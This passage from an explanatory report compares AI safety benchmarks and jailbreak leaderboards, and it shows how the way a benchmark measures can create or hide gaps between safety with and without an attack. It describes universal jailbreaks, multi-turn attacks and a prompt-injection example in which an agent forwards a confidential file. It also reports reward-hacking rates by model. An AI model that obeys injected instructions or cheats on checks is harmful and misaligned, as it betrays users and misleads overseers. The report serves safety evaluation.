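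The leaderboards' categories are mostly harms, such as chemical weapons, and attacks are one way of testing a model within a category. None of the leaderboards has a dimension for ethics or algorithms. This avoids the problem in DeepSight, where a low algorithm score could mean either weak resistance to attack or poor factual knowledge.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that draws harmful responses to more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as hacking. The threshold excludes attacks that succeed on only a few requests by chance. It also fits the goal of attackers, who want a method they can reuse for new requests.

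FAR.AI started from more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built a program that combines them. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI ran 1,500 combined attacks against each of four models. The program assembled 1,000 at random, and an expert guided the choice of the other 500. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

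| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains that the cost consists of API credits, which pay for sending prompts to a model from other programs. The figure therefore depends on the developer's prices as well as the strength of its safeguards. If two models were equally hard to break and one cost three times as much to use, the more expensive one would look three times as secure. Pricing is unlikely to explain the more than two hundredfold difference between Grok and the two strongest models, but it could easily explain a twofold difference between two models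 in the middle of a longer list.

For the two strongest models, $14,200 is a lower bound. FAR.AI found no successful attack, so the figure reflects the cost of its unsuccessful search and would rise with further failed searches. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

According to the press release, these two models "did not fail once", but this is true only of universal jailbreaks. An attack that drew harmful responses to 14 of 20 requests would not count as universal, so both models may have given some harmful responses during the test. FAR.AI also did not assess how useful the responses would have been to a real attacker.

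On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The headline prices are for an attacker with little skill, so someone who knows which techniques tend to work would probably pay much less than $58 or $278. FAR.AI estimates that a person could find some of the successful techniques on public forums in about 15 minutes.

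The test also left out attacks in which the attacker revises the prompt after a refusal and tries again. These attacks did better than fixed templates in the red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as a floor and published it with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known attacks that every leading model should withstand.

The leaderboard gives no score gap because it does not report how the four models respond to plain requests. An earlier FAR.AI test gives one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model refused every direct request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism but failed 98% to 100% of the time under each of three simple attacks. In the MLCommons test, the same model had a lower unsafe rate with attacks than without them. MLCommons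 averaged over a fixed set of attacks on a broad range of topics, whereas Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that would work. One of theirs was a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged on the new one.

### The chance of a break

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company calls a successful attack a break. Its chemical and biological benchmarks each cover 54 models and include both single prompts and conversations designed to obtain help with weapons. The main figure is the chance of a break within one attempt. Three models that Gray Swan added in November had these results:

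| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gemini 4 Neon's chemical rate is about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even 1.4% is not negligible for requests of this kind, because an attacker can try again and the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found weaker safeguards against chemical and biological misuse under sustained pressure.

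The tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system processes, such as a web page or an email. For example, an office worker might ask an AI agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward a confidential file. The injection succeeds if the agent forwards the file. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak, but is the victim here. The instruction may also look harmless, because forwarding a file is an ordinary task. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb instructions does little to prevent this kind of failure.

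Gray Swan reports how often an attacker compromises each model within 15 attacks. iAfrica reports the two best results and the worst, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Developer | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
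| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models came close behind Google's, and open-weight models were generally more vulnerable. The percentages cannot be compared with those from the chemical and biological tests, which allow a single attempt.

Google's models led on prompt injection, but Gemini 4 Neon trailed both OpenAI models on chemical and biological misuse. Neon is a different Gemini 4 model from Argon and Carbon, so the two results don't describe the same model. They still suggest that a developer can be far ahead on one kind of robustness and behind on another, and a single algorithm score would average the two.

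Scores also vary widely between developers when nobody is attacking the model. One of Gray Swan's benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete an ordinary task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a program checks the result. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Better jailbreak defences would not necessarily change any of these figures.

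Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also means outsiders can't check them. Public templates lack this protection, and models' familiarity with them probably explains some of the very low attack rates in ForesightSafety Bench. Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and Nvidia's own model came last on prompt injection.

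### Thousands of human attackers

Gray Swan finds new attacks through public competitions with cash prizes. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models and broke them 157,308 times. Each message counted as one attempt, so the average success rate was 2.8%. Rates ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

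Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, achieved any break, and they averaged 133 each. The 2.8% average is therefore too high for a typical participant, who never succeeded, and too low for the successful minority. As in the FAR.AI results, the results here depend heavily on who is attacking.

Measuring success per message also lowers the rate. A participant who builds up a story over 19 messages and succeeds with the 20th has a success rate of 5% per message and 100% per conversation. The per-message rates are useful for ranking models that faced the same crowd, but they don't estimate how often a determined person would succeed.

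### The Safety Index

Artificial Analysis published its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score made from five evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA, based on a dataset from the company Scale AI.
- CyberSecEval-AA, based on a public set of tests for cybersecurity risks.
- Iris Safety-AA, based on another public evaluation.
- OR-Bench-AA, based on the set of borderline prompts that Al Hasan and Biswas used to measure over-refusal.
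- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis built to test whether refusals hold under common attack techniques.

The original FORTRESS shows what the index is meant to measure. According to Scale Labs, it gives each model two scores, one for how readily the model produces harmful content and one for how often it refuses harmless requests. An ideal model would score low on both. A panel of judge models assesses each response against criteria written for that prompt, which should produce fewer errors than searching for stock refusal phrases.

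Artificial Analysis scores each model with a mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well by refusing every question that mentions a virus.

The weighting can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 98%. With equal weights, the first scores 79% and the second 89%. If refusing harmful requests counted three times as much as answering harmless ones, the first would score 88.5% and the second 84.5%. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about poisons might prefer the second model under either weighting, so it helps to read the two rates separately.

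Averaging can also hide weakness under attack. If an index gives equal weight to four refusal tests, one of them adversarial, a model that refuses every request in the other three and none in the adversarial test still scores 75%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results in the FAR.AI test come close to this pattern. Readers can see the score gap only by comparing the adversarial result with the others.

### Why the index omits bias and manipulation

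The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The first version includes offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It intends to add these areas later.

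Scores are easier to defend when judges agree on what counts as unsafe. Two judges may agree that a model should refuse to help build a nerve agent but disagree about whether a joke about a region is prejudiced or a persuasive sales message is manipulative. If they disagree, a difference between models' scores may come from the judges.

The omission also removes much of what other benchmarks call ethics. The Safety Index measures refusal, with and without attacks, so a high score is not evidence of fairness or honesty. Qwen3-VL, which had the lowest bias score in the Fudan report but refused harmful requests as well as any model there, could score very well on the index, and so could a model that manipulates its users.

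### How far the gap varies between developers

The clearest recent comparison of the same developers under light and heavy pressure comes from Cisco. Its researchers tested 15 closed models from five American developers with roughly 30,000 single messages and nearly 7,000 attacks in conversations, where an attacker can rephrase a request or build up to it gradually. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives these attack success rates:

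| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude models | Low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | Low single digits | Nearly 25% |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | About 18% | 73% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 were similar when an attacker sent one message, but GPT-5.4 was clearly weaker in conversation. Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of the three, more than 55 points. It also had a larger gap than OpenAI's model in the Fudan report, which used different attacks and judges, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one test.

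Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, resisted attacks better in conversation than in single messages. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models in conversation, about 8%. A ranking based on single messages would have placed it behind Claude. A safeguard that reads the whole conversation could produce this pattern, since a longer exchange gives it more evidence of what the attacker wants.

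Attacks in conversation raised the success rate by roughly ten points for Anthropic's models and by more than 50 for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it for Amazon's models, so general statements about "language models" have become a poor guide. These figures don't exactly measure the gap between ethics and algorithm scores, because both columns concern harmful requests and some of the single messages may be disguised.

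The FAR.AI results are consistent with this. In July 2026, two leading models withstood 1,500 attacks, hundreds of which succeeded against their competitors. DeepSight found that every tier did worse on algorithm-level robustness than on ethical safety among models released up to December 2025, but its tier averages are weak evidence of how any particular developer's models perform now.

Settings can matter as much as the developer. With reasoning switched off, Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest success rate in the Cisco test, 88%. Switching reasoning on cut the rate by more than 40 points. A score for this model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode the testers used, and the Cisco researchers found no public benchmark or developer's report that showed the difference.

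### Testing a model or a product

A bare model has no protection beyond what it learned in training. A product adds other safeguards, such as filters that check prompts and responses, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before it answers. The same model can therefore get different safety scores when tested alone and as part of a product, and both scores can be correct.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests that the biosecurity organisation ran for OpenAI before the model's release in November. SecureBio tested several versions, all using the same trained model with different safeguards. When asked for help with evading biological screening, an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused, while the versions with all the public product's safeguards refused every time.

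The product would have scored perfectly throughout, while the bare model would have scored close to zero. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version without the outer filters that refused every request. Testing only the product would have missed the weakness behind the filters, and testing only the bare model would have greatly overstated the risk to the public.

The FAR.AI leaderboard evaluates whole products. FAR.AI credits the strong results of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to several independent layers of protection, so the results don't show how well either model would resist the attacks alone. A developer who trained a model on more jailbreaks might not reproduce those results, because they may depend on the other layers.

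Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without filters. It aims to simulate a motivated attacker, who can leave the filters out of a downloaded model but can't remove them from a closed service. On that reasoning, the difference in testing reflects a real difference in risk.

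The index is less suitable for a company choosing a model for customer service. If the company runs an open-weight model behind its own filters, its customers will use a product that the index has not tested and that may be much safer than the score suggests. A bare-model score is still useful to such a company. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model will want to know that it is reasonably well behaved by default.

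Other evaluators have instead switched off the filters on closed models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, agencies disabled the system-level safeguards of closed American models for a comparison of cyberattack abilities that included the open-weight Kimi K3. This was a sensible way to measure what the models can do, but the public versions have the safeguards enabled, so a reader who took the results as a description of the public products would overestimate the danger. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI argues that companies should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards. The first set shows what could happen if someone got past the safeguards, and the second shows whether the safeguards work.

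Product scores can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regularly testing models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November 2026, most results changed little, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A benchmark run in October would have overstated that model's over-refusal a month later.

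Developers can update a closed product and fix a jailbreak soon after somebody reports it. They can't do the same for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Struppek and colleagues note that a jailbreak for such a model can keep working indefinitely.

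## How the way of measuring produces or hides a gap

The evaluations described so far disagree about the size of the gap between ethical safety and resistance to attack, and sometimes about its direction, partly because of how they measure. Two more benchmarks help show this. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, Stanford University, November 2024) combines five existing tests into a single score. TrustLLM, built by 45 research institutions, scores six dimensions, including ethics and robustness. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, lists recent results for both.

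| Evaluation | What stays the same between the scores | Metric | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | The model; the prompts differ | Safe rate per dimension | Ethics above algorithms for all eight text models with published scores |
| ForesightSafety Bench | The model and the harmful requests | Share of unsafe responses | Worse under attack on average, better for some models |
| Fudan report, by Ma and colleagues | The model; the requests differ | Average safe rate | Worse under attack for all five models on text, mixed for images |
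| FAR.AI, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | The testing conditions for each model; no plain requests | Cost of a universal jailbreak | None reported |
| Gray Swan's tracker | The number of attempts within each benchmark | Chance of a break | None reported |
| Artificial Analysis' index | The prompts for each model | Weighted mean of refusals and answers | Hidden inside the average |
| HELM Safety, main score | The model; the prompts differ | Mean of five tests | None reported |
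| HELM Safety, attack comparison | The model and the harmful requests | Mean score from two judge models | Worse under attack for all nine models |
| TrustLLM | The model; the prompts differ | Score per dimension | Ethics above robustness for all eight models |

In the table, only ForesightSafety Bench and HELM's attack comparison use the same harmful requests with and without an attack. Every other gap mixes the effect of attacks with differences between prompts.

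### Choosing which scores to compare

TrustLLM seems to confirm DeepSight's finding. In the May 2026 results from the Future of Life Institute, eight models average 0.76 on ethics and 0.66 on robustness. The gap is 21 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3 points each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.6 Max.

In TrustLLM, robustness has the second-highest score of the six dimensions. Fairness has the lowest, at 0.37, followed by truthfulness at 0.47. Many benchmarks count fairness as part of ethics. If TrustLLM averaged its fairness and ethics scores, ethics would fall to 0.56 and robustness would score higher than ethics for all eight models. A developer could use the same results to argue for more work on robustness or for more work on bias.

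### Averaging

HELM Safety's score is the plain mean of five tests:

- HarmBench contains requests for harmful content, which HELM sends directly, without jailbreaks.
- SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence.
- BBQ tests social bias with multiple-choice questions.
- Anthropic Red Team reuses conversations in which people tried to get harmful responses from Anthropic's models.
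- XSTest mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them.

The Future of Life Institute collected these results in November 2025. Recalculating the averages for DeepSeek R1 and Grok 4 from the five tests, in the order above, reproduces the published 0.87 and 0.84:

DeepSeek R1: (0.47 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.96 + 0.95) ÷ 5 = 0.866

Grok 4: (0.40 + 0.92 + 0.94 + 0.96 + 0.97) ÷ 5 = 0.838

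| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

R1's average score of 0.87 hides the fact that it failed more than half of HarmBench. It did well on the other four tests, so its average would have been 0.77 even if it had scored zero on HarmBench. HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the difference between the averages of GPT-5 and Grok 4, because the models score almost the same on the other four tests.

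R1's HarmBench score of 0.47 shows that it often fulfilled undisguised harmful requests, since HELM leaves out the attacks. The institute describes HarmBench as a test of jailbreak resistance, so a reader could easily mistake the score for evidence of weak robustness. On Anthropic Red Team, which does contain adversarial conversations, R1 scored 0.96. From the tests' descriptions alone, a reader would have expected R1 to handle undisguised requests better than adversarial ones.

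The 2026 edition of the index has newer HELM results, which the institute retrieved on 31 May.

| Model | HarmBench | Lowest of the five tests | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.99 | BBQ, 0.94 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | XSTest, 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | Three tests tied at 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | BBQ, 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | BBQ, 0.00 | 0.87 |
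| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | XSTest, 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | BBQ, 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | BBQ, 0.14 | 0.67 |

Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3, xAI's HarmBench score rose by 51 points, but its average rose by only 3, mainly because its BBQ score fell from 0.94 to 0.63. GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same average but different weak points.

Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the mean of four tests, without its BBQ score of zero. The mean of all five is 0.70, so the published average is wrong if it is meant to cover all of them. The zero is unlikely to measure bias. According to Stanford AIMS's *BBQ*, HELM runs the test as forced multiple choice, and each question has three options, so random guessing would score about 0.33. Kaiyom and colleagues count only exact matches, so a model that gives its answers in an unexpected format could fail every question.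 Formatting may also explain Mistral's 0.14.

These may be the last HELM results of this kind. Stanford CRFM, the centre behind HELM, stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark* dates the last official release of HELM Safety to November 2025. The newer models did not exist then, and the institute doesn't name who tested them, so small differences between the two tables may reflect a change in procedure.

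### Points, percentages and ratios

Kaiyom and colleagues also sent HarmBench requests to nine models with and without GCG-T, an automated attack. They report that scores were 25.9% worse under attack in relative terms. The average score fell from 0.77 to 0.58, or 19 percentage points.

The choice of unit also changes which model looks worst:

| Model | Plain | Under attack | Drop in points | Relative drop | Increase in failures |
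|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 10 | 10% | 6.4 times |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | 35 | 56% | 2.0 times |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 | 14 | 30% | 1.2 times |

The last column treats the distance from a perfect score as the failure rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses the fewest points but has by far the largest proportional increase in failures, because it had so few to begin with. The ratio shows how much an attack helps, but estimating how much harmful output to expect requires the failure rate under attack. An article that reports only "six times more failures" could make the safest of the three models look the most fragile.

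Grades lose even more information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AILuminate's five-grade scale, on which most systems rate "good" or "very good" in normal use. Nearly every system scored lower under jailbreak attempts, some by a full grade or more. If a system's score drops but its grade stays the same, anyone who reads only the grades would miss the drop.

### Repeated attempts

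If a model fails on a share *p* of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model fails on 2% of attempts, its chance of failing at least once is 18% in 10 attempts, 40% in 25, and 87% in 100. Suppose an evaluation sends each plain request once and each disguised request 100 times, and counts a request as failed if any attempt fails. Even if the disguise has no effect, the failure rates would be 2% and 87%, an 85-point gap that comes entirely from the number of attempts.

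The formula also gives the success rate per attempt from the rate over several attempts. If the attempts are independent, Gray Swan's worst result for prompt injection, 94.3% within 15 attempts, corresponds to about 17% per attempt, and its best, 2.3%, to about 0.16%.

Attempts are often not independent, however. Some requests may fail nearly every time while others never do. Here are three models that all fail 2% of single attempts:

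| How the failures are distributed | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| One request in 10 fails 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 50 always fails, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Two models can get the same single-attempt score even if one is far more dangerous when an attacker keeps trying. Setting the temperature (how much randomness a model uses to choose words) to zero makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so they add little information.

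Data from S-Eval, a benchmark that applies ten kinds of attack to harmful requests, show how far the formula can be off. In IS2Lab's *S-Eval Leaderboard* (2024), the most resistant model has an average attack success rate of 33.99%, with individual attacks ranging from 0.3% to 81.7%. The leaderboard also lists a figure of 95.1%, which appears to be the share of requests on which at least one attack worked. The formula, which assumes that the attacks are independent, gives 99.5%. If so, about 5% of requests withstood every attack, roughly nine times as many as the formula predicts, probably because requests that resist one attack tend to resist others.

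Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the formula understates the risk. A developer that blocks accounts after several suspicious prompts lowers the success rate instead. Testers should therefore measure the rate at the number of attempts they care about rather than extrapolate from a single attempt.

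### Sample size

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model rarely fails. If a model fails at a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3 ÷ *n*, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score.

| Prompts with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
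|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so GPT-5.5's perfect score doesn't rule out a 3% failure rate on similar requests. This uncertainty grows quickly with repeated attempts. A model with no failures in 300 prompts could still have a 1% failure rate, which would give it a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent attempts.

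Small samples can also make a gap appear by chance. Suppose a model passes all 50 plain prompts and fails 3 of 50 disguised ones, a 6-point gap. If the disguise had no effect and the three failures landed at random among the 100 prompts, all three would fall in the same group of 50 about 24% of the time.

Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which tests models on requests about national security and public safety, gives each score a margin of 1.5 to 3.6 points. Models with similar scores can share a rank, as Muse Spark (20.22) and Claude Opus 4.6 (20.52) do. The HELM tables in the institute's index have no margins.

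A large number of responses can also make a score look more precise than it is. The 1,500 attacked responses per model in ForesightSafety Bench come from only 300 requests, each in five versions. If the versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the 1,500 responses may contain little more information than 300 would. In that case, a confidence interval that treats all 1,500 as independent would be too narrow.

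### Item difficulty

R1 scores 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.47 on HarmBench, even though HELM sends both sets without jailbreaks. The gap comes from the requests. Kaiyom and colleagues chose SimpleSafetyTests as a lower bound, with requests that almost anyone would recognise as harmful.

The Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, separates the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of its questions. Stanford AIMS applies it to HELM's HarmBench results. The chance that a model passes an item is:

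*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

Here *θ* is the model's overall tendency to respond safely and *z* is the item's difficulty. A model with *θ* = 2 passes 98% of items with a difficulty of −2 and 50% of items with a difficulty of 2, close to R1's two scores. If a benchmark labels the first set ethics and the second algorithms, it will report a 48-point gap that comes from item difficulty rather than from attacks, even though the model's tendency is the same in both cases. Stewart and colleagues found that models have separate tendencies for different kinds of request, so the Rasch model is a simplification, but differences in difficulty can still produce a misleading gap.

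An easy benchmark can also hide differences between models. Stanford HAI reports that most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety and suggests that the benchmark may no longer separate them meaningfully. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick both averaged 0.91 there. They are 15 to 22 points apart on the Fortress leaderboard, which uses harder prompts that experienced red-teamers wrote while testing them against leading models. Maverick has a risk score (lower is better) of 40.09, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro have 54.89 and 61.68.

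AIR-Bench draws its requests from regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports AIR-Bench scores of 0.48 for R1 and 0.40 for Grok 4, both close to their HarmBench scores and about half their HELM averages. GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90, so AIR-Bench's greater difficulty affects weaker models more. A gap that looks like a general property of language models may therefore largely reflect how many weak ones are in the sample.

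### Leaked test prompts

A model may pass test prompts because they were in its training data. HELM makes this easier by publishing its prompts and responses. According to systems-analysis.ru, the HELM software can record known overlaps between models' training data and test sets, but the record depends on what developers disclose.

Leakage can widen or close a gap, depending on which prompts leak. Suppose a model's true safe rate is 80% on plain prompts and 60% on disguised ones, a 20-point gap. If half of the plain prompts leak and the model passes all of those, the plain score rises to 90% and the gap grows to 30 points. If half of the disguised prompts leak instead, the disguised score rises to 80% and the gap disappears. In both cases, the model's safe rate on new disguised prompts is still 60%.

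Old attacks have a similar effect even without leakage. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* notes that HELM reuses the transcripts as a fixed set of 995 items, although the original attacks targeted 12 configurations of Anthropic's own models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.98 on them. It scored 90.9 on Agent Red Teaming, a test of malicious use and prompt injection that the 2026 index also reports. Lower is better on that test, and the best model scored 41.5. The two tests aren't equivalent, because agents face different risks from chatbots. Still, a high score on old public attacks is weak evidence that a model is robust.

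Developers rarely publish their training data, so it is hard to say how much leakage has affected any particular score. Scale AI, like Gray Swan, keeps some of its test prompts private. The most direct check would be to write new prompts in the same style as the public ones and compare a model's scores on the two sets. A model that does much better on the public prompts has probably benefited from seeing them, if the new ones are equally difficult.

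### Judges whose verdicts shift

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave models a written safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. The study then reworded the policy, and three human annotators had to agree that each rewording kept the original meaning. It also ran the identical prompt three times to measure how often a judge changed its verdict when the prompt stayed the same.

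| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Extra changes from equivalent rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

The effect depended on the kind of rewording. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Equivalent rewording changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge, no more than chance did, but its verdicts still varied between identical runs.

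Real changes to the policy had a much larger effect. Switching from strict to lenient wording changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Verdicts should change when the policy does, but this means two benchmarks that give judges different instructions can get very different scores from the same responses. If a tester uses strict instructions for attacked prompts and lenient ones for plain prompts, the instructions alone could produce a large gap.

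Weng and colleagues deliberately chose a sample from one benchmark in which half the cases were ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so their percentages are probably too high for typical data. But responses to jailbreaks may include more ambiguous cases than responses to plain requests, because models often refuse and then give partial help. Judge error is therefore likely to be larger for jailbreaks.

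Such a difference can create a gap on its own. Let *p* be the true share of unsafe responses, *s* the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. Then:

reported unsafe rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge catches 90% of them. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of safe responses to plain prompts and 15% of safe responses to attacked prompts, the reported unsafe rates are 3.8% and 16.5%. The judge's errors alone create a gap of nearly 13 points. An error rate of 15% is not extreme, since the judge in the MLCommons test wrongly flagged more than twice that share.

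A judge model that refuses to grade harmful text can also hide failures. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on one weak model's HarmBench responses, it graded only 72.8% of them, often because it refused to assess harmful text. If 50 of 100 responses are harmful and the judge refuses to grade 27 of those, dropping the ungraded responses gives an unsafe rate of 23 out of 73, or 32%, instead of 50%. Attacks produce more harmful text, so dropping ungraded responses would tend to shrink the gap. Kaiyom and colleagues chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as judges partly because neither refused.

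### How to check whether a gap is real

A tester who wants to know whether attacks make a model less safe can use the following procedure.

1. Choose at least 300 harmful requests and send each one both plainly and under attack. Include newly written requests as well as public ones, and report the two groups separately. Record the type of harm for each request, so that an average can't hide a weak category.
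2. Fix the number of attempts in advance and give plain requests the same number as attacked ones. Report the results for one attempt and for the full budget.
3. Use one judge with one set of instructions for both conditions. Show the judge the original request instead of the disguised version, and don't reveal which condition a response came from. Count ungraded responses separately.
4. Have people label a random sample of responses from each condition, including responses that the judge called safe. Use their labels to estimate *s* and *f* for each condition and correct the reported rates.
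5. Send harmless requests in both conditions, including inside the attack templates, to see whether the model refuses because of the template itself.
6. Calculate a 95% interval for the difference between the two conditions. Treat each request, with all its attacked versions, as one unit.
7. Repeat the judging with reworded but equivalent instructions. A gap that disappears when the wording changes is not reliable.

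Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 6 of 300 plain requests and to 15 of the same 300 requests under attack. Three requests fail in both conditions, so 12 fail only under attack and 3 fail only when plain. The difference is (12 − 3) ÷ 300, or 3 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 5.5 points, so the gap is probably real but small.

If the human labels show that the judge wrongly flags one more safe response in every 100 with an attack than without one, the gap shrinks to about 2 points. The interval then runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. The human labels also add uncertainty. With 100 labelled safe responses and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 points, twice the original gap. A gap of 40 points would still be clear after this correction, but confirming one of 3 points takes thousands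 of human labels or a much better judge.

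## Why training teaches refusal better than resistance

Some of the gap remains after careful measurement. In ForesightSafety Bench, models gave about five times as many unsafe responses to the same requests with an attack as without one. The way developers train models partly causes this gap, although the evidence ranges from controlled experiments to loose patterns across a few models.

### How safety training works

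A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, including knowledge that people could use to do harm.

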